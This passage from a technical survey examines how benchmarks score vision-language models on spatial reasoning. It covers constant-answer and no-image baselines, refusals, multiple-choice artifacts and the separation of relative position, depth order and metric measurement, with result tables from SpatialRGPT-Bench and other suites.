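| Within 10% | 20% | 11% |
| MRA | 0.49 | 0.31 |

A half-to-twice score of 68% could therefore come from measuring varied objects well or from repeating one memorized number. SpatialVLM's 37.2% is ambiguous for the same reason. Its test set mixes many kinds of question, so the true answers must vary much more than in these examples, but a single constant would still match its score if σ were about 1.4. Two thirds of the true answers would then be within a factor of about four of the median. Chen and colleagues do not report a constant-answer baseline, which would show whether one number could match SpatialVLM's score.

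The constant guess that minimizes average relative error is below the median, because the relative error of a low answer is bounded. For σ = 0.7, the best constant is 39% below the median and cuts the average error from 0.66 to 0.52. *SpatialDuet* uses a similar idea to raise a model's score on VSI-Bench without giving the model any new information about the room. It samples several answers from the model and returns the value that does best under MRA, which raised the overall score by 1.05%. Multiplying all answers of one type by a factor fitted on separate development questions added another 1.57%.

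A constant guess can be hard to beat on real benchmarks too. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tests models on measuring biological specimens. Guessing one fixed size for each type of measurement comes within 20% of the true value on 41.0% of its questions, roughly what the log-normal calculation gives for σ just under 0.4. Fifteen of the 18 models scored lower, and the best, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 62.2%.

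Some of those 15 models did use the images. InternVL3.5-8B scored only 26.3%, but its answers ranked the specimens well by size (a correlation of 0.70 within each type of measurement). Correcting for its average bias on each type raised its score to 50.9%. A band score alone cannot distinguish a model that can tell which specimen is larger but gets the scale wrong from one that learns nothing from the images.

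Researchers disagree about whether to report a constant baseline. Yang and colleagues report the score for always giving each task's most frequent answer. In their 2024 tests, 7 of 12 open-source models scored below the chance-level baseline. *From Indoor to Open World* instead sets the baseline for numerical questions at zero. It argues that someone guessing without any knowledge of the data could give any answer from centimetres to hundreds of metres, and that a frequency baseline leaks information from the reference answers.

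A VLM can guess better than someone who knows nothing about rooms, because its training data includes facts such as the typical height of a door, about two metres, and may include scans of similar rooms. A metric score means little without the constant baseline, which measures how much of the score can be earned just because the answers fall in a narrow range. The baseline has to use the reference answers to do this.

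Scores can rank questions wrongly by difficulty if they aren't corrected for what a model would score by always giving the most frequent answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial and physical reasoning, asks a series of questions about each item. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 27.5% on the fourth question and 41.4% on the fifth, which is meant to be harder. Every model scored higher on the fifth question until the researchers corrected for this baseline.

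Benchmark builders can also lower the score a constant answer gets. *ReVSI* keeps only 5% of armchairs between 75 and 95 cm in size, because so many armchairs are about that size. A constant answer of 85 cm would get an MRA of at least 0.8 on every armchair in that range.

### Refusals and answers that are not numbers

In 2023 and 2024, some leading models often declined to give measurements. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V in November 2023, it gave a number for 1.0% of the questions, often explaining that the image had no precise reference for measurement. Liao and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently refused. They counted refusals as wrong, so its success rate was 0.79%.

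A success rate that counts refusals as wrong measures a model's willingness to answer more than its ability to estimate. When Liao and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason from reference objects in the picture, its success rate rose by more than 40 points. On VSI-Bench, where the prompt ends with "Do not respond with anything other than a single number!", the same model scored an MRA of 63.1 out of 100 for object sizes on a subset of the videos. A refusal is also a defensible reply to many photographs, because their scale is ambiguous. Counting it as wrong rewards a guess over an accurate statement that the scale can't be determined from the picture.

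The alternative is to leave refusals out, as Cheng and colleagues do when they average the relative error, but this has the opposite fault of rewarding refusals. A model that answers three easy questions with an error of 0.1 and refuses seven hard ones gets a better average than one that answers all ten with an error of 0.4.

In the SpatialVLM results, the ranking of models depends on whether non-numeric answers are counted as wrong or left out. The comparison model, PaLM 2-E, which has the same design but did not train on the spatial questions, gave a number 88.8% of the time, compared with 99.0% for SpatialVLM. Its answer was between half and twice the human answer on 33.9% of all questions, compared with 37.2% for SpatialVLM. Among numeric answers, the rate is about 38% for both, so much or all of SpatialVLM's gain over all questions may have come from giving a number more often. LLaVA-1.5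 has the highest rate among numeric answers, at 62%, but it gave a number for only 20.9% of the questions and may have answered only questions that were easy for it.

Models have mostly stopped refusing in this way, but they still make formatting errors. *From Indoor to Open World* (2025) reports that Claude-4-Sonnet scored 0.7% on four-option questions about direction, where random guessing would score 25%. It attributes the low score to the model's failure to follow the answer format.

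Scores also depend on how answers are read. When a reply ignores the format, that benchmark's program takes the last number in the text, so "1.2 m, give or take 0.2" would count as 0.2. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 convert every answer to metres. *RSLiveBench-UAV* requires vehicle dimensions in millimetres and converts nothing, so a correct length in metres scores zero. *UVLM* (2026), a tool for comparing VLMs, reports the share of unreadable answers separately, so a reader can see whether a low score reflects bad estimates or bad formatting.

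### Why multiple choice gives a different score

Some benchmarks avoid these problems by offering answer options, but the options may supply information that the photograph does not. For example, a model that cannot tell whether a room is 4 m or 40 m long can get the order of magnitude from the options. Yang and colleagues also generated options for the numerical questions in VSI-Bench, drawing them from a range around the true value and redrawing them if two were too close together, but they score these questions by MRA.

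In multiple-choice questions, the spacing of the options sets an implicit error tolerance. Suppose a model estimates 2.64 m when the true value is 2.0 m, and picks the nearest option. If the options are 0.8, 2.0, 3.6 and 5.0 m, it picks 2.0 m and is marked right. If they are 1.4, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.5 m, the same estimate leads it to pick 2.7 m, which is marked wrong.

Random guessing also earns marks, and it earns more when there are fewer options. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) corrects for this with chance-adjusted accuracy, (A − r) / (1 − r), where A is accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from random guessing. An accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.5 with four options and 0.25 with two.

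The correction assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to choose any position. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares free-form answers to a question about volume with answers to a five-option version, where random guessing scores 20%. The third option is always correct, so a model that tends to choose the middle option would score far above 20% without using the image.

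Headline scores often combine multiple-choice and numerical questions. *CORA* describes the overall VSI-Bench score as the plain average of eight tasks, four scored by multiple-choice accuracy and four by MRA. A model can therefore reach the same overall score by choosing well among options or by estimating sizes that vary little.

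## How benchmarks separate relative position, depth order and measurement

A model that averages 60% on a mixed set of spatial questions might confuse left with right, misjudge which object is nearer, or order objects correctly by depth but get their distances in metres wrong. To tell these errors apart, a benchmark needs questions that each depend on a single skill and that a model can't answer in some other way. The second requirement is harder to meet. For example, cups are usually on tables, so a model can answer "Is the cup on the table?" correctly for most photographs without examining them.

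### Relative position: the same objects rearranged

Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), which Liu, Emerson and Collier published in 2023, has about 10,000 items. Each pairs an existing photograph with a sentence such as "The cup is left of the kettle", and the model decides whether the sentence is true. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) lists 70.1% as the best score among VSR's original baselines. If true and false sentences are equally common, guessing scores 50%, so the best baseline is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

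VSR's photographs show objects where people normally put them. Kamath and colleagues released What'sUp in the same year to remove that regularity, photographing the same objects in different arrangements. For example, four photographs might show one cup on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table, so only the arrangement can determine the answer. A model that always picks "on" would get one in four right, the same as random guessing, but it would score much higher on ordinary photographs, where most cups are on something. According to Wasi and colleagues, the best original baseline for What'sUp scored 60.4%.

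### Depth order: points, boxes and rooms

*SpatialMind* (2026) describes BLINK, a 2024 benchmark that turns 14 classic computer-vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. In its relative depth task, the model chooses which of two marked points in an image is closer to the camera. Because the points are marked, the model doesn't need to find a named object first. A point can also lie on a bare wall or floor, where typical object sizes offer little help. The other tasks include matching points between images and detecting manipulated images, so an overall BLINK score is weak evidence of how well a model judges depth.

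CV-Bench also mixes skills, but it divides them into two halves, as described in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026). The 2D half covers spatial relations and counting in ordinary photographs. The 3D half covers depth order and relative distance, with answers from Omni3D, the collection of 3D boxes that also supplied SpatialRGPT-Bench. Relative distance here means the distance between objects in the scene, as in "Is the cup or the chair closer to the refrigerator?" This differs from depth order because the cup and the chair could be equally far from the camera but at different distances from the refrigerator. A single score for the 3D half combines depth order and relative distance.

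EmbSpatial-Bench has about 3,600 multiple-choice questions on pictures of rooms, covering six relations: left, right, above, below, close and far. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) count 1,206 depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and 600 in CV-Bench. They give "Is the chair closer to the camera than the table?" as an example of a depth question.

A model's depth-order score can depend greatly on the benchmark. Min and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight VLM, on CV-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench. Combining their results, and leaving out questions about objects at nearly the same height in the picture, the model got about 97% right on CV-Bench and 70% on EmbSpatial-Bench. The clutter of the rooms, the number of answer options and the way a question identifies its objects may all contribute to the gap. In both benchmarks the farther object is usually also higher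 in the picture, so even the 97% may not come entirely from judging depth.

### Mirrored pictures and rotated options

3DSRBench tests spatial relations in single images, such as whether one object is in front of or next to another. Some images have unusual viewpoints, where the regularities of eye-level photographs are weaker. One scoring option repeats each question with the image mirrored.

Mirroring an image reverses left and right but doesn't change depth order or lengths. If a cup is left of a kettle in the original, it is right of the kettle in the mirrored copy. A model that answers "left" out of habit will therefore get one copy of the question wrong, and it gets no credit if both answers must be right. On a depth-order question, a model that changes its answer between the two copies must be wrong on one of them.

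Rotating the answer options also reduces the credit a model can earn by guessing. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* explains circular evaluation, in which a question with k options appears k times with the options rotated. The strict version gives credit only if the model answers correctly every time. For a question with two options, random guessing then succeeds one time in four. Adding a mirrored copy, also with rotated options, lowers that to one in sixteen.

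These repetitions multiply the number of model runs. In the same evaluation, ordinary scoring ranked models in broadly the same order as circular scoring, and most of the results use ordinary scoring. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it does not show how many of a model's correct answers would stay correct if the options were rearranged.

*ChainSpace* (2026) reports that a small VLM, apparently Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 53.3% on 3DSRBench with circular scoring, and 54.1% after further training on spatial data. Its score rose 2.6 points on questions about how an object relates to the viewpoint and 1.2 points on questions about what is in front, both more than the overall gain of 0.8 points.

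### Measurement: five kinds of length

The templates in SpatialVLM, which Chen and colleagues used to generate training questions, show how a question about the same relation can require either a comparison or a measurement. "Which is more towards the left?" is a relative-position question, while "How much to the left?" requires a length. Likewise, a depth-order question about two objects becomes a metric question if it is changed to how far one is behind the other. The objects and the picture are the same in each pair, so a difference in performance comes from the kind of answer required.

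Q-Spatial Bench divides its measurements by what the model has to measure. Liao and colleagues use five categories:

| Category | Example for the kitchen photograph |
|---|---|
| Width of an object | How wide is the refrigerator? |
| Height of an object | How tall is the kettle? |
| Horizontal distance | How far apart are the cup and kettle on the counter? |
| Vertical distance | How far is the shelf above the counter? |
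| Direct distance | How far is the cup from the refrigerator handle? |

The breakdown matters because the question types differ in how a model can answer them without working out the geometry. A model can guess the height of a kettle or refrigerator from typical heights, but a cup and a kettle have no typical distance between them.

#### Results from 2023 and 2024

Chen and colleagues tested SpatialVLM in late 2023 on 331 qualitative questions, such as which of two objects is wider or farther left. Human raters judged the free-form answers. SpatialVLM got 75.2% right, ahead of LLaVA-1.5 at 71.3% and GPT-4V at 68.0%. Its lead over LLaVA-1.5 was 13 questions. The questions cover both relations in the picture plane and 3D relations, but the results table gives one figure for all of them. Chen and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5 did well on picture-plane relations but worse than SpatialVLM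 on 3D ones, though they describe this as an anecdotal impression.

SpatialVLM did much worse on the quantitative questions, where only 37.2% of its answers fell between half and twice the human answer. PaLM 2-E, the comparison model without the spatial training, scored 33.9% on these questions and 50.4% on the qualitative ones. Training on two billion questions, half of them numerical, thus added 3.3 points to the quantitative score and 24.8 to the qualitative one. Comparing objects may be easier to learn than measuring them, or the human estimates used as reference answers may have been too inaccurate to show an improvement. The results do not show which explanation is right.

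Liao and colleagues took more accurate reference measurements from 3D scans. The table gives the share of answers within a factor of two of the true length for three commercial models from 2023 and 2024. The number of questions in each category is inferred from the published percentages, which fit these numbers exactly if each question was asked three times.

| Category | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
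|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 22 | 93.9% | 30.3% | 31.8% |
| Width | 23 | 81.2% | 44.9% | 43.5% |
| Direct distance | 36 | 78.7% | 42.6% | 8.3% |
| Vertical distance | 29 | 71.3% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| Horizontal distance | 60 | 49.4% | 10.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4o's estimates were within a factor of two of the true value for 94% of heights but only 49% of horizontal distances. Knowledge of typical object sizes could explain part of the gap. Guessing the same value for every object of a given kind can be within a factor of two 92% of the time, as calculated in the previous section. GPT-4o could therefore score about as well on heights by recognizing each object and recalling its usual height.

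Size priors can't explain all the results in the table, because direct distances have no typical value either, and GPT-4o got 79% of them right. The experts chose which distances to mark, so the horizontal ones may have been harder for reasons other than being horizontal. GPT-4V's scores were low partly because refusals counted as wrong.

Both sets of results are too old to describe current models, but they showed that a single score for "spatial reasoning", or even for "measurement", could hide differences of 40 points.

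### Two broad suites that report a profile

Later benchmarks combine many kinds of question and report each kind separately. Wang, Tan and colleagues took this approach in 2025 in *SITE*, which has 8,068 multiple-choice questions, 4,260 about images and the rest about video. Most of the questions come from 30 existing datasets. Those datasets contained 223,083 questions about spatial ability, but spatial relations and counting dominated, so an average score over all of them would have mainly reflected those two categories. The team therefore sampled evenly across six categories.

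On their chance-adjusted scale, GPT-4o scored 54.6 out of 100 on spatial relationships and 26.9 on 3D information. On questions with four options, that would mean about 66% and 45% correct. All nine models they tested scored at least 21 points lower on 3D information than on relationships. But the 3D information category covers more than depth order, including folding a flat pattern into a cube and working out how a camera moved. People also found it harder, scoring 54.7 on it and 73.0 on relationships.

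SpatiaLab, the benchmark by Wasi and colleagues, has 1,400 questions about real photographs, in six categories and 30 narrower types. The photographs are deliberately crowded, with an average of about 21 objects, 12 of them only partly visible, and about three layers of depth. Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open-ended version. A language model grades the open-ended answers. It agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of answers, so grading errors could explain differences of a few points between models.

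The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5-mini had the highest open-ended score, at 40.9%, while people scored 64.9%. With options, the best model was InternVL3.5-72B at 54.9%, and people scored 87.6%. The three categories closest to the skills in question give a more informative comparison:

| SpatiaLab category | GPT-5-mini, with options | People, with options | GPT-5-mini, open-ended | People, open-ended |
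|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positioning | 62.7% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
| Depth and occlusion | 54.8% | 74.1% | 34.7% | 50.2% |
| Size and scale | 44.8% | 88.9% | 42.5% | 65.5% |

Of the three areas, GPT-5-mini had its lowest raw open-ended score in depth and occlusion, but people also got half of those questions wrong, and the model was closest to them there. It trailed people most in size and scale, in both formats. That category includes comparing the sizes of objects as well as judging how large they are, so it is only a rough guide to metric reasoning.

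### Scores of the 2026 models

The newest scores come from *Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own tool-using system with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and two recent Google Gemini models, tested without tools in November. On BLINK, GPT-6 Sol scored 82.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 85.9%, GPT-6 Astra 89.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 93.2%. The best 2024 score that Wasi and colleagues list for BLINK is GPT-4o's 59.0%.

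The next table lists these results with others. SITE scores are chance-adjusted and the rest are plain accuracy, so the rows are not comparable.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| BLINK, all 14 tasks | 59.0 (GPT-4o) | 93.2 (Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026) |
| EmbSpatial-Bench, six relations | 49.1 (Qwen-VL-Max) | 81.6 (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| SITE, images and video | 37.8 (GPT-4o) | 61.5 (GPT-5, August 2025) |
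| MMSI, questions about several images | 41.8 (GPT-5) | 74.2 (Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026) |
| ViewSpatial, directions and orientations from two viewpoints | 45.5 (GPT-5) | 60.5 (Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026) |

BLINK as a whole is close to saturated, so a better model has little room to show its advantage, but its relative-depth task may not be. If the 14 tasks count equally, a model could reach 93.2% with perfect scores on 12 of them and about 53% on the other two, which is barely above chance on a two-option question. GPT-6 Sol's results showed a milder version of this unevenness. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues added their tools, its BLINK average rose by 4.3 points but its score on BLINK's multi-view questions rose by 21.8, so it must have missed more than a fifth of those questions without the tools.

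Depth order on CV-Bench is also close to saturated for objects that differ clearly in distance, since an open-weight model from 2025 got about 97% of such questions right. EmbSpatial-Bench still had room for improvement in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 81.6% over all six relations, according to *ChainSpace*.

SITE is harder to interpret because people scored only 67.5 on average. That average comes from seven participants answering 300 questions, so it is not exactly comparable with GPT-5's 61.5 on the full benchmark. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* found GPT-5 at human level on spatial relations and metric measurement in a wider set of tests, though the model still made mistakes about perspective. Human level is a modest standard for measurement because people judge absolute distances in pictures badly. The evaluation also includes knowledge of typical object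 sizes in metric measurement, so a model can reach human level partly by recalling those sizes.

The frontier models had much more room to improve on questions that require another viewpoint or several pictures. People get about 97% on MMSI, more than 20 points above the best of the four models. On SPAR-Bench, which combines 20 tasks including geometric estimation and matching across views, the four scored between 57% and 69%. On ViewSpatial, Gemini 4 Argon got 92.0% on directions from the viewpoint of a person in the picture, but 62.4% on directions from the camera's viewpoint, which ought to be easier. A three-billion-parameter model from the benchmark's builders got 83.6% on the camera questions. Part of the frontier models' deficit may therefore come from not knowing the benchmark's conventions, such as where "front" ends and "front-left" begins.

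In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% on a broad spatial suite, while people scored 87.8%. The gap was smallest in the category for interaction with objects and largest in the category for spatial understanding, where GPT-5.4 scored 44.3% and people scored 85.7%. According to the paper, the main difficulty is keeping track of spatial relations as the viewpoint changes.

The most detailed recent scores for metric estimates come from VSI-Bench, which asks questions about videos of rooms. *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro a mean relative accuracy of 72.7 out of 100 for the sizes of objects and 37.8 for the distances between them. GPT-4o, released about 18 months earlier, scored 43.8 for sizes and 5.3 for distances. Distance estimates have improved a great deal but remain far less accurate than size estimates. Video gives a model several views of a room, so distances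 are unlikely to be easier to estimate from a single photograph.

GPT-6 Astra can do much better under favourable conditions. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) gave it pictures from robot tasks together with the camera's parameters, which supply information that an ordinary photograph lacks. Its depth estimates in three examples were off by a few centimetres on average. Three examples are too few to establish how often it does this well, but they show that a current VLM can sometimes produce usable metric depth from pictures and camera parameters without a depth sensor.

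### Whether the three skills are really separate

In principle, measurement includes the other two skills. A program given the exact positions of the cup and the kettle in metres could work out which is on the left and which is nearer. The reverse does not hold, since a program can determine that the kettle is nearer without determining by how much.

Distance estimates can be approximately correct and still give the wrong depth order. Suppose a cup is 1.9 m from the camera and a kettle is 2.1 m away. A model that overestimates the cup's distance by 10% and underestimates the kettle's by 10% places the cup at 2.09 m and the kettle at 1.89 m. Both answers pass a 10% tolerance, but they put the objects in the wrong order. Doubling both distances would keep the order but fail the tolerance.

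Yu and colleagues give an example of how scoring a metric question can miss an error in depth order. The question states that a cable duct is 3.3 m from the camera and asks for the depth of a spray bottle. The stated depth removes much of the scale ambiguity, so the model mainly needs the ratio between the two distances. The reference answer is 5.5 m, and GPT-5 answered 2.6 m. That is wrong by more than a factor of two, and it places the bottle in front of the duct when the bottle is 2.2 m behind it. An answer of 2.8 m would also have put the bottle in front of the duct, but it would have counted as correct under the half-to-twice rule.

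A similar question from Zhang, Tian and colleagues gives the depth of a ladder as 2.1 m and asks for that of a whiteboard, which is 4.9 m. An early version of their system, built on GPT-6 Sol, answered 1.8 m and so reversed the order too. The later version used a tool that estimates relative depth, which put the ladder at 0.315 and the whiteboard at 0.765 in arbitrary units. Multiplying 2.1 m by the ratio of these numbers gives 5.1 m. The measurement required only arithmetic because the tool had supplied the ratio, which contains the order, and the question had supplied the scale.

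A model can often answer metric questions about familiar objects without estimating depth, because it can rely on their typical sizes. To judge whether a chair or a long table beside it is nearer, the model has to find evidence in the image. A question that requires a number can therefore be easier than one that requires only a choice. Scores on SIBench, a collection of spatial tests that Yu and colleagues assembled, are consistent with this. GPT-5 scored 0.76 on estimating object size and 0.68 on relative distance, and the three other models in the detailed comparison also did better on size. The comparison is only suggestive, because relative distance in SIBench may include distances between objects as well as distances from the camera, and the two tasks may use different scoring rules. VSI-Bench scores sizes and distances by the same rule, so the gap between them is better evidence that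 "measurement" involves at least two skills.

Differences between models also suggest that the skills are partly separate. On SIBench, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.80 on spatial relations, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.69, but GPT-5 led on object size (0.76 to 0.61) and relative distance (0.68 to 0.57). If all these tasks drew on one underlying ability, the same model should usually lead on all of them.

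In SpatiaLab's multiple-choice format, two small models had nearly the same overall score but different strengths. Gemma-3-4B scored 40.6% overall, and SpaceQwen2.5-VL-3B, which its makers specialized for spatial questions, scored 40.1%. Gemma did better on relative positioning (45.8% to 37.7%), and SpaceQwen did better on size and scale (50.8% to 37.3%). A user who needed rough sizes would prefer SpaceQwen, but couldn't tell that from the overall scores.

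Even that advice would depend on the question format. Without answer options, SpaceQwen's score on size and scale fell from 50.8% to 11.9%, below Gemma's 15.1%. Its apparent strength in judging size was mostly an ability to choose among the sizes listed as options.

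## Metric scores obtained without the image

A model can use the usual height of kettles to answer "How tall is the kettle?" without the image, and its answer will often fall within the benchmark's tolerance band. A blind test measures how often this works. The tester reruns the benchmark without the images, keeps the questions, answer options and scoring rule the same, and compares the two scores.

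Testing models without the image is older than today's VLMs. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on a popular visual question answering dataset could answer from the question text alone. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) covers a task in which a program moves through a simulated house to answer questions about it. Simple programs that received only the question beat most existing methods or came close to them.

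### Ways of withholding the picture

Some VLMs accept a question without an image. Others require one, so testers give them a plain grey picture instead. Asked for the size of a kettle, a model with no image may answer from general knowledge, while a model with a grey image can sensibly reply that there is no kettle to measure. *Ill-Posed by Design*, the study of 12 open-weight VLMs mentioned earlier, compares the two methods on questions about the sizes of everyday objects. Qwen3.5-397B came within 10% of the true size on 30.3% of questions with no image, but on 1.2% with a grey one. LLaVA-v1.6 gave a readable number for one of 331 questions when it had a grey image, while Molmo-7B returned nothing unless it had some image. A tester who used only grey images would have concluded that Qwen3.5 had learned almost nothing about typical sizes.

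The instructions also affect the score. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1 without images on questions from three benchmarks, two of them medical. The model scored higher when it was simply asked the question than when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess. When the missing image isn't mentioned, models often describe a picture that does not exist. Blind tests commonly tell the model to guess, and such tests may underestimate how much of a benchmark models can answer without images.

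### What a blind score can show

A high blind score means that many of a benchmark's questions can be answered correctly without the image, but a model may still use the image when it has one. Suppose a benchmark asks for the heights of ten kettles, eight of which have the usual height. A blind model that always gives the usual height gets eight right, and a model that measures every kettle accurately from its photograph gets ten. The difference of two understates how much the second model used the photographs, because it also measured the eight kettles whose height could be guessed.

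A low score without the image can mean that the questions require the image, or that the model refuses to answer or knows little. On the 331 questions above, scores without the image ranged from 3.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 36.9% for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5. Singla and colleagues tested six small open-weight models on questions about 540 images, and accuracy fell to between 1% and 9% when they withheld the image. They conclude that the questions cannot be answered from text alone, but they did not test larger models, which might have known more.

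*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has a more demanding control, because it uses a frontier model. GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% of 522 visual tasks with the images or other media, and 6.6% without them. Without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four every time, which suggests that most of the passes were luck. One question asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, and the model correctly answered no without the image. Repeating the test is less useful for metric questions about familiar objects, because a model that recalls a typical height will give nearly the same answer every time, even without the image.

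### The scores on SpatialRGPT-Bench

Cheng and colleagues included a blind baseline when they introduced SpatialRGPT-Bench in 2024, and it showed that some metric questions hardly needed the image. The baseline, GPT-4, received only the text of each question, preceded by the object's class. GPT-4V also received the photograph. Two rows in each table below are for images with numbered marks on the objects. KOSMOS-2 and RegionVILA are VLMs that accept a marked region as input. The SpatialRGPT models learned from 8.7 million generated spatial questions, and all but one of them also receive a relative depth map.

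The first table gives the percentage of answers within 25% of the reference answer:

| Model | Direct distance | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Width | Height | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no image | 21.6 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 52.3 | 48.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4V | 29.7 | 25.4 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 68.4 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 24.3 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 30.8 | 42.8 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4V, marked image | 25.7 | 22.1 | 33.9 | 45.8 | 62.4 | 54.2 |
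| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, marked image | 12.8 | 20.4 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| KOSMOS-2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| RegionVILA-7B | 22.3 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 35.5 |
| SpatialRGPT-7B, no depth map | 35.1 | 59.0 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 54.9 | 95.3 |
| SpatialRGPT-7B | 41.2 | 65.6 | 51.9 | 49.6 | 57.9 | 95.3 |
| SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-3B | 44.6 | 63.1 | 50.9 | 42.9 | 63.2 | 93.5 |
| SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-8B | 45.9 | 68.0 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 61.7 | 95.3 |

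The second gives the average relative error, or for direction the average error in degrees:

| Model | Direct distance | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Width | Height | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no image | 1.29 | 2.08 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 83.7° |
| GPT-4V | 0.92 | 2.75 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.57 | 69.9° |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.76 | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.96 | 78.2° |
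| GPT-4V, marked image | 1.02 | 2.36 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 55.5° |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, marked image | 1.15 | 1.79 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.11 | 33.3° |
| KOSMOS-2 | >10 | >10 | 2.26 | 5.42 | 3.82 | 104° |
| RegionVILA-7B | 1.30 | 3.26 | >10 | >10 | 1.61 | 79.8° |
| SpatialRGPT-7B, no depth map | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 17.1° |
| SpatialRGPT-7B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 15.4° |
| SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-3B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 10.4° |
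| SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 9.7° |

On width questions, GPT-4 without the image came within 25% of the true value 52.3% of the time. GPT-4V, which had the image, did so 51.1% of the time, and SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-8B, the best trained model overall, did so 48.9% of the time. The percentages imply about 133 width questions, so the three models are effectively tied, with fewer than five questions between them. The average error was lower with the image, at 0.37 for GPT-4V and 0.28 for SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-8B, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4, so the models that had the image probably made fewer very large mistakes.

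On direct distance the order reverses. Blind GPT-4 scored 21.6%, GPT-4V 29.7% and the trained model 45.9%. On horizontal distance the gap between the blind model and the trained one was 56 points. Blind GPT-4's average direction error was 83.7 degrees, compared with about 90 for random directions.

The width comparison is not quite equal, because Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4 what each object was, while the SpatialRGPT models had to recognize it from a marked region. They are also much smaller than GPT-4, so they probably know less about the world. An experiment with their training data suggests that they had to learn typical sizes. Without width and height questions in training, SpatialRGPT-7B scored 22.8% on width and 21.2% on height, far below blind GPT-4. With those questions it scored 49.6% and 57.9%, but its horizontal distance score fell by 3.7 points and its vertical distance score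 by 2.9.

Height depended more on the image than width did. GPT-4V beat blind GPT-4 by 20 points on height, but it may have done so without measuring anything. "Table" covers both coffee tables and dining tables, and a model that sees which kind it is can choose a better typical height.

The qualitative questions ask for comparisons such as which of two objects is wider or farther left. The scores are percentages correct:

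| Model | Below/above | Left/right | Big/small | Tall/short | Wide/thin | Behind/front | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no image | 64.2 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4V | 63.3 | 46.7 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 36.8 | 53.6 | 37.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4V, marked image | 75.0 | 55.2 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 54.3 |
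| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, marked image | 44.2 | 40.0 | 34.0 | 47.3 | 41.3 | 46.4 | 42.3 |
| KOSMOS-2 | 28.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 17.0 |
| RegionVILA-7B | 30.8 | 47.6 | 35.8 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 49.1 | 40.5 |
| SpatialRGPT-7B, no depth map | 99.2 | 99.0 | 79.2 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| SpatialRGPT-7B | 99.2 | 99.0 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-3B | 99.2 | 100.0 | 81.1 | 88.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 91.5 |
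| SpatialRGPT-VILA-1.5-8B | 99.2 | 100.0 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 92.7 |

GPT-4 scored 57.8% overall without the images, GPT-4V scored 58.1% with them, and the best trained model scored 92.7%. GPT-4V answered only two more of the 657 questions correctly than GPT-4 did. The trained models' scores show that the photographs contain enough information to answer nearly all the questions. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions and answers, SpatialRGPT-7B still scored 90.0%, so its score did not depend on the exact wording it had trained on.

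The GPT-4 row probably contains a copying error. Two pairs of neighbouring columns have identical scores, and the six scores average about 54%, while the overall figure is given as 57.8%. If the overall figure is right, the blind model answered about 64% of the big/small and wide/thin questions correctly. That would be plausible, since it's possible to guess without the image that a bus is bigger than a bicycle.

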